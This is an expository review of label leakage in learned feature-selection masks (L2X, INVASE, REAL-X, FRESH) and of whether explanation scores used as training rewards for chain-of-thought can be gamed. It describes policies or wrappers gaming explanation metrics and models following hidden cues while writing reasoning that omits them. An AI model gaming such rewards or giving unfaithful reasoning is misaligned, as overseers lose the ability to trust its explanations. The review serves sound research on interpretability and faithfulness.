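# Label leakage through learned selection masks when explainers are used as reward models

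## Selectors, masks and explainers used as rewards

Feature selection for single inputs is a branch of interpretable machine learning. Given one input and one prediction, a method marks the parts of the input that should account for the prediction, such as a few words of a film review or the outline of the heart on a chest X-ray. Researchers usually check the result by hiding everything the method did not mark and measuring how well a model can still predict the label from what remains.

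The check can fail because the program that chooses the parts has processed the whole input, so its choice can itself signal the answer. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) ran a published method on images of handwritten digits and allowed it one pixel per image. The system still classified 96% of the digits correctly, far more than the value of one pixel could support. Researchers call this failure label leakage and have documented it well in systems that train one model to choose the parts and another to predict from them.

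In 2026, several groups used explanation scores as rewards for training language models, hoping to produce reasoning text that the answer actually depends on. The results on images and tables give a reason to look for leakage in these rewards, but showing that it occurs there would still take a separate argument and separate experiments.

### An input, a mask and a predictor

For example, a patient record contains a temperature of 38.9 °C, a heart rate of 96 and a height of 171 cm, and the label to predict is either pneumonia or a common cold. A selector reads all three entries and outputs a mask such as [1, 1, 0], which keeps the temperature and heart rate and hides the height. A masking step then replaces the height with a special token rather than a zero, because zero could be a real value. The predictor receives only this masked record and outputs a probability for each diagnosis.

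In symbols, $x$ is the input, $s$ the mask, $x_s$ the kept values, $f$ the predictor and $y$ the label. It helps to write the explanation as a pair, as Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, do:

$$(s,\; x_s) = ([1,1,0],\; [38.9,\, 96]).$$

Puli and colleagues keep the mask in the pair because a number's meaning depends on its position. For example, a heart rate above 110 can occur in a healthy patient, but a temperature of 110 °F is almost always fatal. The predictor therefore needs the mask to identify which entries it has received. But the mask also shows that the selector chose these entries and no others. A selector that hid the height of every pneumonia patient and the temperature of everyone else would reveal the diagnosis through the positions alone. This is called encoding, which Puli and colleagues formally define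 as a conditional dependence between the label and the selection, given the kept values.

Global feature selection picks one fixed set of features for a whole dataset. The mask is the same for every patient, so it carries no information about any individual patient's label. Local selection lets the mask vary from input to input, which makes it useful for explaining individual predictions but also means the mask can leak the label.

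The usual training objective does nothing to close it. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, write the loss over $N$ examples as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{s_i}\big[\,L(f(x_i\odot s_i),\,y_i)+\lambda\lVert s_i\rVert\,\big],$$

where $x_i\odot s_i$ is the masked input, $L$ penalises wrong predictions, $\lVert s_i\rVert$ measures how much the mask keeps, and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping more. The intention is that a selector under this pressure will keep only the features that matter most. But the formula rewards accurate prediction from few features, and no term in it asks whether the accuracy came from the values or from the mask. Oosterhuis and colleagues stress that the predictor can recover the mask exactly from the masked input, so both are available to it.

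### Where the mask comes from

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced local selection of this kind under the name "instancewise feature selection". Its method, L2X, trains a selector network over a whole dataset to maximise the mutual information between the kept features and the label, which measures how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. This quantity is intractable to compute exactly, so L2X maximises a lower bound on it. After training, the network assigns a weight to every feature of a new input in one forward pass, and the $k$ features with the largest weights become the explanation. L2X is called an amortized explainer because it is trained once and then reused for every later explanation. Methods that probe the model separately for each input, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, need thousands of model evaluations per explanation.

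The alternative is to optimise a separate mask for each input. Fong and Vedaldi did this for images in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). Their mask gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and they blur the masked region or replace it with noise or a constant colour. With the classifier fixed, they use gradient descent to search for the smallest deletion that lowers its score the most.

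Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, note that this kind of search normally takes more than 100 iterations per image and overfits the mask to the image. It can also find adversarial artifacts. In one of their examples, a mask alters a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, and the classifier no longer recognises the cat. Such a mask scores well without explaining the classifier's decision. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a masking network on 250,000 images. They acknowledge that the network could in theory learn adversarial masks too, but found that this was hard in practice because one network has to produce masks for every image.

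That protection works against quirks of a single image. It does little against a convention that holds across the whole dataset, such as "keep a pixel in this corner for a seven", which an amortized selector is well suited to learning. Joint training matters because a convention is useless unless the predictor can decode it. In L2X, the predictor is a new network, and each gradient step updates it together with the selector, so the predictor can learn to decode labels from the masks as the selector learns to encode them.

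Training the predictor separately from the selector keeps it from learning a code in which the selector's masks signal the label. Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random masks, which keep each feature with probability one half regardless of the input. These masks carry no information about the label, so the predictor has no code to learn. The same method produces an evaluator, a predictor used only to score explanations. Dabkowski and Gal instead use the original classifier, frozen, as the predictor. It cannot learn a code either, but partly hidden inputs differ from its training data, so its outputs on them may be unreliable.

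### Explaining the data or explaining a model

So far the label $y$ has been a diagnosis in a record. It could also be the output of a trained classifier, in which case the explanation is about the classifier rather than the disease. L2X was built for this second use. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) recasts the L2X objective as fitting a selector and predictor to the outputs of a fixed classifier.

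Being true to the model can conflict with being true to the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of computing Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The observational version lets correlated features share credit. The interventional version breaks the correlations, so only features the model uses receive credit. The observational version gave body mass index some credit in a mortality model trained without it.

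Which behaviour is better depends on the question. For applicants a bank's model had rejected, the interventional ranking was a much better guide to lowering their predicted risk of default. For gene expression data with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking recovered more of those 40.

The evaluator is an awkward tool for checking whether a language model's reasoning is genuine, because that is a question about the model. As a separate predictor, the evaluator resists labels encoded in the selection mask, but Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that its results therefore concern the label and not the original model's behaviour. Querying the original model avoids this problem but, according to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), routinely means testing combinations of features that never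 arise in practice.

### Chain of thought, saliency and faithfulness

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. It fits the scheme above fairly well, with tokens as the features and the final answer as the label. A mask over the tokens marks the parts of the reasoning that matter for the answer.

Text can "matter" in two senses. Saliency is the causal effect of a token or step on the final answer, which can be measured by deleting, truncating or corrupting the text and checking whether the answer changes. Faithfulness is how accurately the text reflects the process that produced the answer. The standard argument is that saliency is necessary for faithfulness, because if the model would have given the same answer with any other text in that place, the text was not the process behind the answer. Saliency is not sufficient, because text can push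 the model towards an answer while leaving out the real reason for it.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* that a chain of thought can be both influential and unfaithful. They added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a randomly chosen option, and selected the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. They counted a chain as unfaithful if it did not acknowledge the cue as a reason. They also tracked the model's confidence in its final answer after every reasoning step. In small models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, confidence in the suggested answer often rose during chains that never acknowledged the cue.

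The same experiments also cast doubt on the claim of necessity. In QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, confidence was often high from the start and stayed flat, even when the chain openly attributed the answer to the cue. Such a chain reports a true reason without visibly changing the model's confidence. It counts as faithful if the text need only be an accurate report, but not if the text must be the computation itself. The experiments cover only two cues and a handful of multiple-choice datasets, but one clear case of influence without faithfulness is enough to show that a saliency score cannot substitute for a faithfulness score.

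There is some demand for a reward that would make reasoning chains better reflect how models reach their answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that models often follow a hint without mentioning it, and that they may keep writing long after settling on an answer. Training on correct answers alone does not seem to fix this. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) summarises earlier work in which such training raised accuracy without making the chain faithful or causally important.

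### From diagnostic to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) produces responses, a reward function scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several responses, or rollouts, to the same question and compares them with each other. In its basic form, rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

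$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Every token of the rollout receives this same advantage. The update makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

Suppose the reward is correctness plus an explanation score, and four rollouts all reach the correct answer with explanation scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Correctness cancels out, and the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Scores of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. So on questions that the policy already answers reliably, the explanation score alone sets the direction of the update, and tiny differences in it can count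 as much as large ones.

An explainer reward is computed from the output of an explanation method. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) derives one from a learned attention mask over the chain of thought. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an explainer reward for models that reason about images. According to *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026), *Saliency-R1* traces attention from the answer through the reasoning text to the image, and the reward is the share of the resulting map that falls inside a box supplied with the question.

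*Why2Speak* (2026) trains models to decide whether to intervene. A wrong decision earns a reward of 0 and a correct one earns 1, or 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision. Comparing decisions with full and shortened reasoning is a sensible diagnostic, but when the difference is rewarded, a policy could in principle get the bonus by delaying its verdict until the last line, whatever the earlier lines contain. *Why2Speak* uses probes of the model's internal activations only for evaluation, so there is at least one measurement that training does not directly optimize.

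An explanation score can rise sharply without any improvement in the explanation. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper around a classifier of film reviews that detects masked inputs and adjusts the classifier's confidence on them. The wrapper raised one standard explanation score from 0.18 to 0.89, while predictions and explanations on ordinary reviews stayed essentially the same. They designed this exploit by hand, but reinforcement learning can find one without a designer because it reinforces whatever scores above the group average.

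*CRoS* (2026) reports that using existing causality metrics as training rewards for chains of thought led to less informative reasoning and less self-correction. It attributes this to the way those metrics alter the content of the steps they test. Its own reward shuffles the order of the steps without changing their content, and it reports gains of 3.0% in answer accuracy and 13.8% in faithfulness, which suggests that rewards for causal influence can work. The harm from the earlier metrics shows that optimising a causality score can make the text worse, but it is not itself label leakage.

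It is uncertain whether findings about selectors apply to these rewards, because the setups differ. L2X trains a selector network across the whole dataset alongside a predictor that can decode its masks. If an optimiser instead fits a new mask to each rollout while the language model's weights stay frozen, no selector persists between inputs to build up a code. The policy does persist, however, and it writes the text that the mask covers. Any leakage would therefore have to come through that text, or through the answer the optimiser uses as its target when fitting the mask.

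## How the choice of features can carry the answer

Puli and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a contrived selector. The task is to tell bacterial pneumonia from a common cold, and the selector reads the whole patient record, including symptoms, vital signs and lab results. If the record makes pneumonia likely, the selector keeps only the patient's height. Otherwise, it keeps only the hair colour. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but by checking which one is visible, a predictor given only the masked record can match the accuracy of one given the full record.

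To separate what the mask reveals from what the kept values reveal, Puli and colleagues use an indicator $E_v$, which equals 1 when the selector chooses the subset $v$ and 0 otherwise. With $x_v$ for the values in that subset, the explanation supports the prediction $P(y\mid x_v, E_v=1)$, whereas the values alone support only $P(y\mid x_v)$. An explanation is encoding if it shows, with more than zero probability, a subset and values for which

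$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v .$$

The label still depends on whether the selector chose $v$, even when the values in $v$ are known. For example, a height of 171 cm barely changes the probability of pneumonia, but knowing that the selector chose to show the height raises it sharply.

Encoding requires that the displayed values leave open whether the selector would choose this subset, and that knowing it did changes the probability of the label. Global feature selection cannot encode, because it always chooses the same subset. A selector that picks between temperature and heart rate according to random noise in the record cannot encode either, because its choice is unrelated to the diagnosis.

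A mask that correlates with the diagnosis may still be harmless. Suppose a selector always keeps the temperature and adds the heart rate only when the temperature is above 39 °C. Its larger masks will correlate with pneumonia, but a reader can work out the mask from the temperature, so the mask adds no information about the diagnosis. Puli and colleagues describe non-encoding explanations as "what you see is what you get", meaning that the label is exactly as predictable from the explanation as from the displayed values.

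### Three kinds of encoding

The height and hair-colour selector uses position-based encoding, in which the location of the kept features signals the label and their values hardly matter. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) described a version for text, where researchers call the selected words a rationale. The selector keeps the first word of a text if the label is 0 and the last word if it is 1. This rationale is as short as possible and enough to predict the label, so it satisfies the usual training objective. The same paper mentions a less conspicuous code, in which the selector highlights full stops in positive reviews and commas in negative ones.

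In prediction-based encoding, the kept words look relevant. Puli and colleagues imagine film reviews of two forms. One says that the writer's day was terrible and then calls the film either good or not great. The other calls the film either not great or terrible and then says that the day was not great. If a review says that the day was terrible and the film not great, a selector can read all of it, conclude that it is negative and keep only "terrible", because that word on its own is a stronger sign of a bad review than "not great". But "terrible" describes the day here, so it would have appeared in the same place even if the film had been good. The selector would then have kept something else. The selector's choice to keep "terrible" therefore reveals the verdict on the film, even though the word's presence in the review leaves that verdict uncertain.

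Marginal encoding involves a control-flow feature, which decides which other features determine the label. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, cardiac imaging is the better guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector that shows the right image without the troponin value has picked real evidence, but its choice also reveals whether troponin was abnormal. A doctor reading the explanation cannot tell why that image mattered more than the other.

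Puli and colleagues reduce this to three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each showing 0 or 1. If $c=1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 and $1-a$ otherwise. If $c=0$, the label depends on $b$ in the same way. The selector shows only $a$ when $c=1$ and only $b$ when $c=0$, so it never shows $c$.

Suppose the explanation shows $a=1$. Someone who knows only that $a=1$ has to average over the two settings of $c$. Half the time the label copies $a$ and equals 1 with probability 0.9. The other half it follows $b$, about which $a$ says nothing, so the probability is 0.5:

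$$P(y=1\mid a=1)=\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.7 .$$

Someone who also knows that the selector chose $a$ can infer that $c=1$. This raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, the same as if they had seen all three coins. However, $c$ does not predict the label on its own, since the probability given only $c$ stays at 0.5.

Marginal encoding can occur without a selector trained to produce it. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention-based model in which one token directs attention to either of two others but contributes no content. As the attention becomes sharper, the model's predictions converge on the true probabilities. Taking the token with the highest attention score as the explanation then yields a marginal encoding, because the explanation never includes the token that directs attention. The example is artificial, but it shows that explanations taken from an accurate model's attention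 weights can still be marginal encodings.

### How much a mask can carry

A mask that keeps exactly $k$ of $d$ features can take $\binom{d}{k}$ different forms, so it can carry at most

$$\log_2\binom{d}{k}\ \text{bits}.$$

An image of a handwritten digit in the standard dataset has 784 pixels. A selector that keeps one pixel can choose among 784 masks, so its choice can carry up to 9.6 bits. Identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits, so this is more than enough for the one-pixel code behind L2X's 96% accuracy. Keeping two pixels allows 306,936 masks, or 18.2 bits. If the selector keeps 20 tokens from a 100-token text, its choice can carry at most about 69 bits, while a yes-or-no label needs only one.

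These figures are upper limits. A mask that never changes carries no information, and most of the information in a mask that depends on the input may be unrelated to the label. Even so, demanding a shorter explanation is a poor defence, because a tighter limit on features reduces what the values can carry much more than what the mask can carry. If pixels were only black or white, the value of a single kept pixel could carry at most one bit, while its position could carry up to 9.6.

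Masks can also carry label information when the labels are uncertain. Jethani and colleagues point out that each mask can serve as an index into a list of probability forecasts, which the predictor looks up without using any feature values. If a mask keeps at most one pixel of a 784-pixel image, there are 785 possible masks, counting the empty one. For a label with two classes, that is enough to encode probabilities from 0 to 100% in steps of about 0.13 percentage points.

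### What joint training rewards

Room for a code does not mean that training will produce one. For that, Jethani and colleagues turn to the objective that jointly trained systems maximise:

$$\max_{\beta,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_\beta(s\mid x)}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda R(s)\big].$$

This objective is essentially the earlier loss with its sign reversed. $q_\beta$ is the selector, $f_\theta$ the predictor, $m(x,s)$ the masked input and $R(s)$ the penalty on the number of features kept. The objective covers INVASE, which makes a separate random keep-or-hide decision for each feature, with a penalty for each one kept. It also covers L2X, which replaces the penalty with a fixed limit $k$. Maximising over $\beta$ and $\theta$ together lets the predictor adapt to the selector's code.

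Jethani and colleagues prove two results about this problem. The first is that when the full input determines the label without noise and there are at least as many features as classes, a system that maximises the penalised objective keeps at most one feature per input. Their proof assigns each class its own feature. The selector infers the class from the full input and keeps the matching feature, and the predictor learns the assignment and classifies perfectly. Any solution that keeps more features has a larger penalty and cannot predict better, so its objective value is lower.

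Under the lemma, a one-feature explanation need not be a code, since a single feature may really determine the label. But if no single value does, as with digits, perfect prediction from one feature has to come from the mask. The lemma also describes the best possible solution, which gradient descent may not find. Better optimisation would not fix the problem, because here a better optimiser gets closer to the code.

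The other result concerns control-flow features in data that follow a decision tree. In one of Jethani and colleagues' examples, the sign of feature 11 decides whether the label depends on features 1 to 8 or on features 4 to 10. One selector keeps every relevant feature, including feature 11, while another keeps only the features at the end of the branch. Because the two branches end in different sets of features, the second selector's mask identifies the branch, and the predictor can apply the right rule without receiving feature 11. Both selectors allow equally good predictions, but the second keeps fewer features, so it scores better under the objective for any $\lambda>0$.

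This argument holds only if the branches end in different sets of features. If both ended in the same set and differed only in how they used it, the mask would not show which branch was taken, and dropping the control-flow feature would hurt the predictions. When the argument does hold, the problem is harder to notice than with a one-pixel code, because everything in the explanation is relevant evidence and an expert checking it would find nothing wrong with the features it includes.

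*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tried giving the selector a prediction made from the full text, so that it could select words to justify that prediction. The paper notes that this makes leakage worse in a purely cooperative game. Once the prediction is accurate, the selector only has to encode it in its choice of words.

### When the explainer starts from a class

So far the selector has had to work out the label from the input. Many explanation methods are instead given a class and score features by how much they support it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its feature scores change with the class it is explaining. SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, three of the most widely used methods, are class-dependent. Keeping only the top-scoring features then keeps the evidence for the chosen class and drops the evidence against it. In their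 example, a patient's chance of readmission is 55% given the full hospital discharge note, but omitting "denies" from "denies chest pain" may make it appear to be 80%.

If the chosen class is the true label, a subset of the features can predict the label better than all of them together. The proof uses two features. The first, $x_1$, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the second is always ½. The probability that $y=1$ is their average. When $x_1=0.2$, this probability is 0.35. If the label is 1, the method hides $x_1$ and shows the constant, so an evaluator gives class 1 a probability of 0.5, which is higher than 0.35. If the label is 0, the method shows $x_1$, and the evaluator gives class 0 its true probability of 0.65. The shown feature always predicts the label at least as well as the full input, and sometimes better.

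An explainer with access to the label can leak it by leaving out contrary evidence, without encoding the label in the mask. This can happen even when the evaluator estimates the probability correctly for every subset and infers nothing from the selection itself. Training the evaluator on random masks stops it from decoding a mask but does not prevent this leakage.

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that processing the input $x$ cannot increase the information it contains about the label $y$. An encoding selector that reads only the input can therefore raise the accuracy of a tiny explanation to that of the full input but, on average, no higher. Access to the true label adds information that the input does not contain. An explanation that consistently outperforms the full input therefore points to label access, provided the evaluator's estimates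 are sound.

Using the model's predicted class instead of the true label removes the excess on average, because the prediction is computed from the input, but individual cases can still have it. In another construction by Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, which has two binary features, the predicted class has a true probability of 0.5 for some inputs, but the explanation shows only the favourable feature, which raises the apparent probability to 0.9. The explanation understates the probability for other inputs, which balances the average but does not help a clinician who reads only one highlighted note.

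One study tested ten methods for scoring features on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. For each method, an evaluator trained on random masks predicted the label from the top-scoring 1% of features, then the top 2%, and so on. On all three datasets, when the seven class-dependent methods received the true label, many of them produced a subset from which the evaluator predicted the label better than from the full input.

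An imperfect evaluator could also make selected features score higher than the full input, for instance if it handles small subsets better than large ones. In theory, methods that never receive the label cannot beat the full input, but two such methods each scored slightly above it on one dataset. Their excess gives a rough measure of the evaluator's error. The class-dependent methods exceeded the full input by more, so leakage looks like the main cause, although the comparison doesn't show exactly how much of their excess it explains.

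The remedy they propose is to score a set of features by how well it preserves the whole distribution over labels, not the probability of one class. They define the value of a mask as

$$v_x(s)=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid m(x,s))\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction from the masked input departs from the prediction from the full one. Hiding "denies" now lowers the score, because it moves the prediction away from 55%. SHAP-KL divides this value among the features by the Shapley rule for each input separately, and FastSHAP-KL trains a network to do it in one pass.

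The gains were uneven in a comparison where the class-dependent methods used the predicted class. The scores are average log-likelihoods of the true label, so values closer to zero are better. On the retinal photographs, FastSHAP-KL scored −1.400, against −1.443 for the best class-dependent method. On the heart recordings, the best methods of the two types were practically tied, at −0.068 and −0.069. On the discharge summaries, LIME was slightly ahead of SHAP-KL, at −0.614 to −0.618. The difference was much larger in a further test on ordinary photographs, where SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and its class-dependent counterpart scored −1.461. The case for the remedy is therefore solid where the explainer would otherwise have the true label, but mixed where it has only a prediction.

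Preserving the predicted distribution over classes fixes class dependence, which is a different fault from encoding. L2X and INVASE pursue almost the same objective as a method that preserves the distribution, yet they can still encode the answer in their choice of features because they train the predictor jointly with the selector. Explaining a single class is sometimes appropriate. A chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria growing should ask about that one outcome for every molecule. Class dependence becomes a problem when the explained class varies with the input and someone then reads the explanation as evidence for that class. A mask fitted to support whatever answer a chain of thought reached would be class-dependent in this sense.

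### Are such systems faithful by construction?

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) built a text classifier called FRESH in three stages. A support model reads the full text and assigns each word an importance score. An extractor turns the scores into a snippet, for example by keeping the top-scoring fifth of the words. A separate classifier then trains on the snippets alone and makes the final prediction. They argue that the snippet is a faithful explanation because the classifier sees no other text, however complex the classifier is and even if the importance scores are poor. This argument is a serious objection to the concern about selectors.

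If the mask stays fixed, changing a hidden word cannot change the classifier's output. But the selector reads the hidden words too, so changing one can change the mask. In the three-coin example with $a=1$ and $b=0$, the selector shows $a$ when $c=1$, and the predictor outputs 1. When $c=0$, the selector shows $b$, and the predictor outputs 0. Changing $c$ therefore reverses the prediction, even though $c$ appears in neither explanation.

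*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample for text. A black-box classifier reads the full review and predicts its sentiment. A selector keeps the first word if the prediction is positive and the first two if it is negative, and a second classifier learns to recover the prediction from those words. The result has the same architecture as a genuine rationale model and the accuracy of the black box. To disguise the scheme, the paper has the selector instead keep the three most positive words when the prediction is positive and the three most negative when it is negative. A single network can then learn to imitate the black box and selector together, so nothing in the finished system looks suspicious.

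Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe such a system as "predict-select-predict" because a hidden prediction comes before the selection. In one of their examples, a reviewer is disappointed that a film about the history of Iran is so short. The model has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews, but its selector, trained to imitate human highlights, shows "disappointed" instead. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would flip the prediction, but a user who reads the highlight would conclude that the model had overreacted to the word "disappointed".

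They accept that such a highlight is faithful in the narrow sense that the predictor received nothing else, but they conclude that this is not enough, because users take a highlight to be the reason for the decision. That conclusion seems right. Jain and colleagues say that the snippets are faithful with respect to the final classifier, which is true, but the claim does not extend to the whole system, which includes the selector.

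There is some evidence that hidden words steer real selectors. Zheng and colleagues trained two rationale models on film-review sentences and replaced single words with near-synonyms. Among replacements that left the prediction unchanged, the rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the first model, more than 70% of the changes in selection were at words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who had studied ten of the models' decisions then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. These results show that the selected words are a poor guide to why the selector chose them. Such instability is not itself encoding, since a selector may switch between equally good words.

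Jacovi and Goldberg tested FRESH more directly by training a classifier to guess its decisions from the mask alone, without any words. The classifier was right 35.4% of the time on news articles in four categories, against 25% for random guessing, and 54.2% of the time on film reviews in two classes, against 50%. These results hint that the mask carries information about the decisions, but Jacovi and Goldberg caution that they do not prove the predictor uses it. The test also did not control for the visible values, and as the temperature example above shows, a mask can correlate with the label and still add no information beyond those values.

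The design of FRESH suggests that the signal should be weak. The final classifier's errors never reach the extractor, so training doesn't push the extractor to encode the label in its choice of snippet. But the extractor's scores come from a model trained to predict the label from the full text, and the classifier trains on the extractor's snippets instead of random ones. If the shape of the snippet happens to correlate with the label, the classifier can learn that correlation.

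Jacovi and Goldberg suggest reversing the order, so that the predictor first decides from the full text and the selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same decision. This makes the hidden prediction explicit, and the selector can no longer influence the outcome. They present the highlight only as supporting evidence for a decision already made. Because the highlight now explains a predicted class, it has a weakness that Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath later identified. The selector can get the same decision from the predictor by leaving out the words that counted against it.

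## What experiments found in jointly trained selectors

Unlike FRESH, L2X and INVASE give the selector an incentive to encode the label, because they train it together with the predictor on one objective. In 2021 Jethani and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data, handwritten digits and chest X-rays, and their results are some of the most direct evidence of what joint training does. Researchers working on text had encountered the same problem two years earlier, but their experiments are harder to interpret.

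### L2X, INVASE and a control

Both methods have to train a network through a keep-or-hide choice, which has no gradient. L2X's selector assigns each feature a probability. L2X then makes $k$ draws from these probabilities and keeps every feature drawn at least once, so a mask contains at most $k$ features. During training, L2X replaces the draws with a smooth approximation that gradients can pass through.

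INVASE selects or drops each feature separately. It samples a mask and makes that mask more likely if the predictor did well with it. To reduce noise in this signal, INVASE subtracts the score of a second predictor that receives the full input, much as GRPO subtracts the group average. The subtraction doesn't change which selector is best.

In both methods the predictor learns only from masks that the selector produces. Jethani and colleagues proposed REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random masks instead. They also built a control, BASE-X, which uses the same penalty and gradient estimator as REAL-X but trains the predictor on the selector's masks. Without this control, any advantage of REAL-X could have been due to better optimisation alone.

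### Digits

The digit experiment used 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A network that received all 784 pixels classified 97.8% of the test images correctly. For each method, Jethani and colleagues tried several limits or penalties and chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of that accuracy. They then gave the same selections to a separately trained evaluator. The table shows the results and those of the X-ray experiment described below, with lower ranks being better.

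| Method | Joint training | Digits, own predictor | Digits, evaluator | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, evaluator | Radiologists' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | yes | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 3.57 |
| INVASE | yes | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | yes | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% | 2.29 |
| REAL-X | no | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 1.08 |

L2X is the clearest case. In its chosen setting, it selected a single pixel from each image. Given only that pixel, the evaluator scored 11.4%, about what it would get by labeling every image a one, the most common digit in the test set. Nearly all of L2X's 96.0% accuracy therefore came from the position of the pixel.

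In BASE-X, the code took a different form. For some images of ones and sevens, the selector kept a few pixels or none, and the predictor still identified the digit. An empty mask contains no evidence about the image, so the predictor must have learned what an empty mask stood for.

INVASE's fall from 93.1% to 50.3% is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues observed that its selector kept much the same pixels for every digit, and attributed this to poor optimisation when there are many features. A mask that barely changes cannot carry much information about the label. Part of the fall therefore probably has a cause other than leakage, which is that INVASE's predictor could specialise in one familiar set of pixels while the evaluator had to handle any set.

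The evaluator's random training masks keep about 392 of the 784 pixels, and almost never fewer than 300, so it has to extrapolate when it receives an image with only a few pixels. This could exaggerate the drops for INVASE and BASE-X, but it hardly matters for L2X, since no evaluator could identify a digit from the value of one pixel.

REAL-X also has an advantage in this test because its selector trains against a predictor built the same way as the evaluator, so it learns to pick pixels that this kind of network handles well. REAL-X still lost 7.1 points when the evaluator replaced its own predictor. A code learned from the selector's masks cannot explain that loss, because the REAL-X predictor never trained on those masks. The selector had probably adapted to quirks of the particular predictor it trained with. A gap of several points between a method's own predictor and an evaluator is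 therefore not enough to show joint encoding, though a gap of 85 points is.

### Artificial data with a known answer

Jethani and colleagues wrote the rules that generate the labels in the artificial datasets, so they knew which features a correct explanation should contain. Each input has eleven features, drawn independently from a normal distribution. The sign of feature 11 decides which of two formulas sets the probability of the label. The two formulas use features 1–2 and 3–6 in the first dataset, 1–2 and 7–10 in the second, and 3–6 and 7–10 in the third.

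Feature 11 appears in none of the formulas, but it affects the label for every input, so a correct explanation always includes it. REAL-X included it every time. The jointly trained methods mostly left it out:

| Inputs for which the method kept feature 11 | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 100% |
| Second dataset | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% | 100% |
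| Third dataset | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% | 100% |

In theory, a jointly trained selector at its optimum would never keep feature 11. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's remaining selections to incomplete optimisation. L2X can keep the feature for another reason, because it does not penalise features within its limit. L2X's highest figure, on the third dataset, fits that explanation. Its chosen limit there was five features and both formulas use four, which leaves one place for feature 11.

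INVASE erred mainly by missing relevant features. It found only 80% to 86% of them on the three datasets, while REAL-X found 93% to 98%. Only 1.1% to 3.1% of the features INVASE kept were irrelevant, compared with 2.6% to 10.7% for REAL-X.

Predictive performance differed much less than it did on the digits. The researchers measured it with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. On the first dataset, INVASE had an AUROC of 0.803 with its own predictor and 0.740 with the evaluator. REAL-X had 0.782 with its own predictor and 0.774 with the evaluator.

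Eleven features have only 2,048 possible subsets, so Jethani and colleagues could check the evaluator against a better standard by training a separate model for every subset and scoring the selections again. INVASE now reached 0.767 on the first dataset, so the evaluator's error had accounted for over 40% of INVASE's apparent loss. The rest of the loss remained, and REAL-X still scored highest, at 0.798. This is good evidence that INVASE's predictor was getting information from the mask, but it also shows that the evaluator can overstate the size of a gap.

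A selector can also omit a relevant feature without producing an accuracy gap. On the first dataset, L2X kept the control-flow feature for fewer than a quarter of inputs, yet its accuracy was slightly higher with the evaluator (68.4%) than with its own predictor (67.1%). Comparing only those two accuracies would not have revealed the omission. The researchers found it because they knew the rule that generated the data, which they would not know for real data.

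### Chest X-rays and two radiologists

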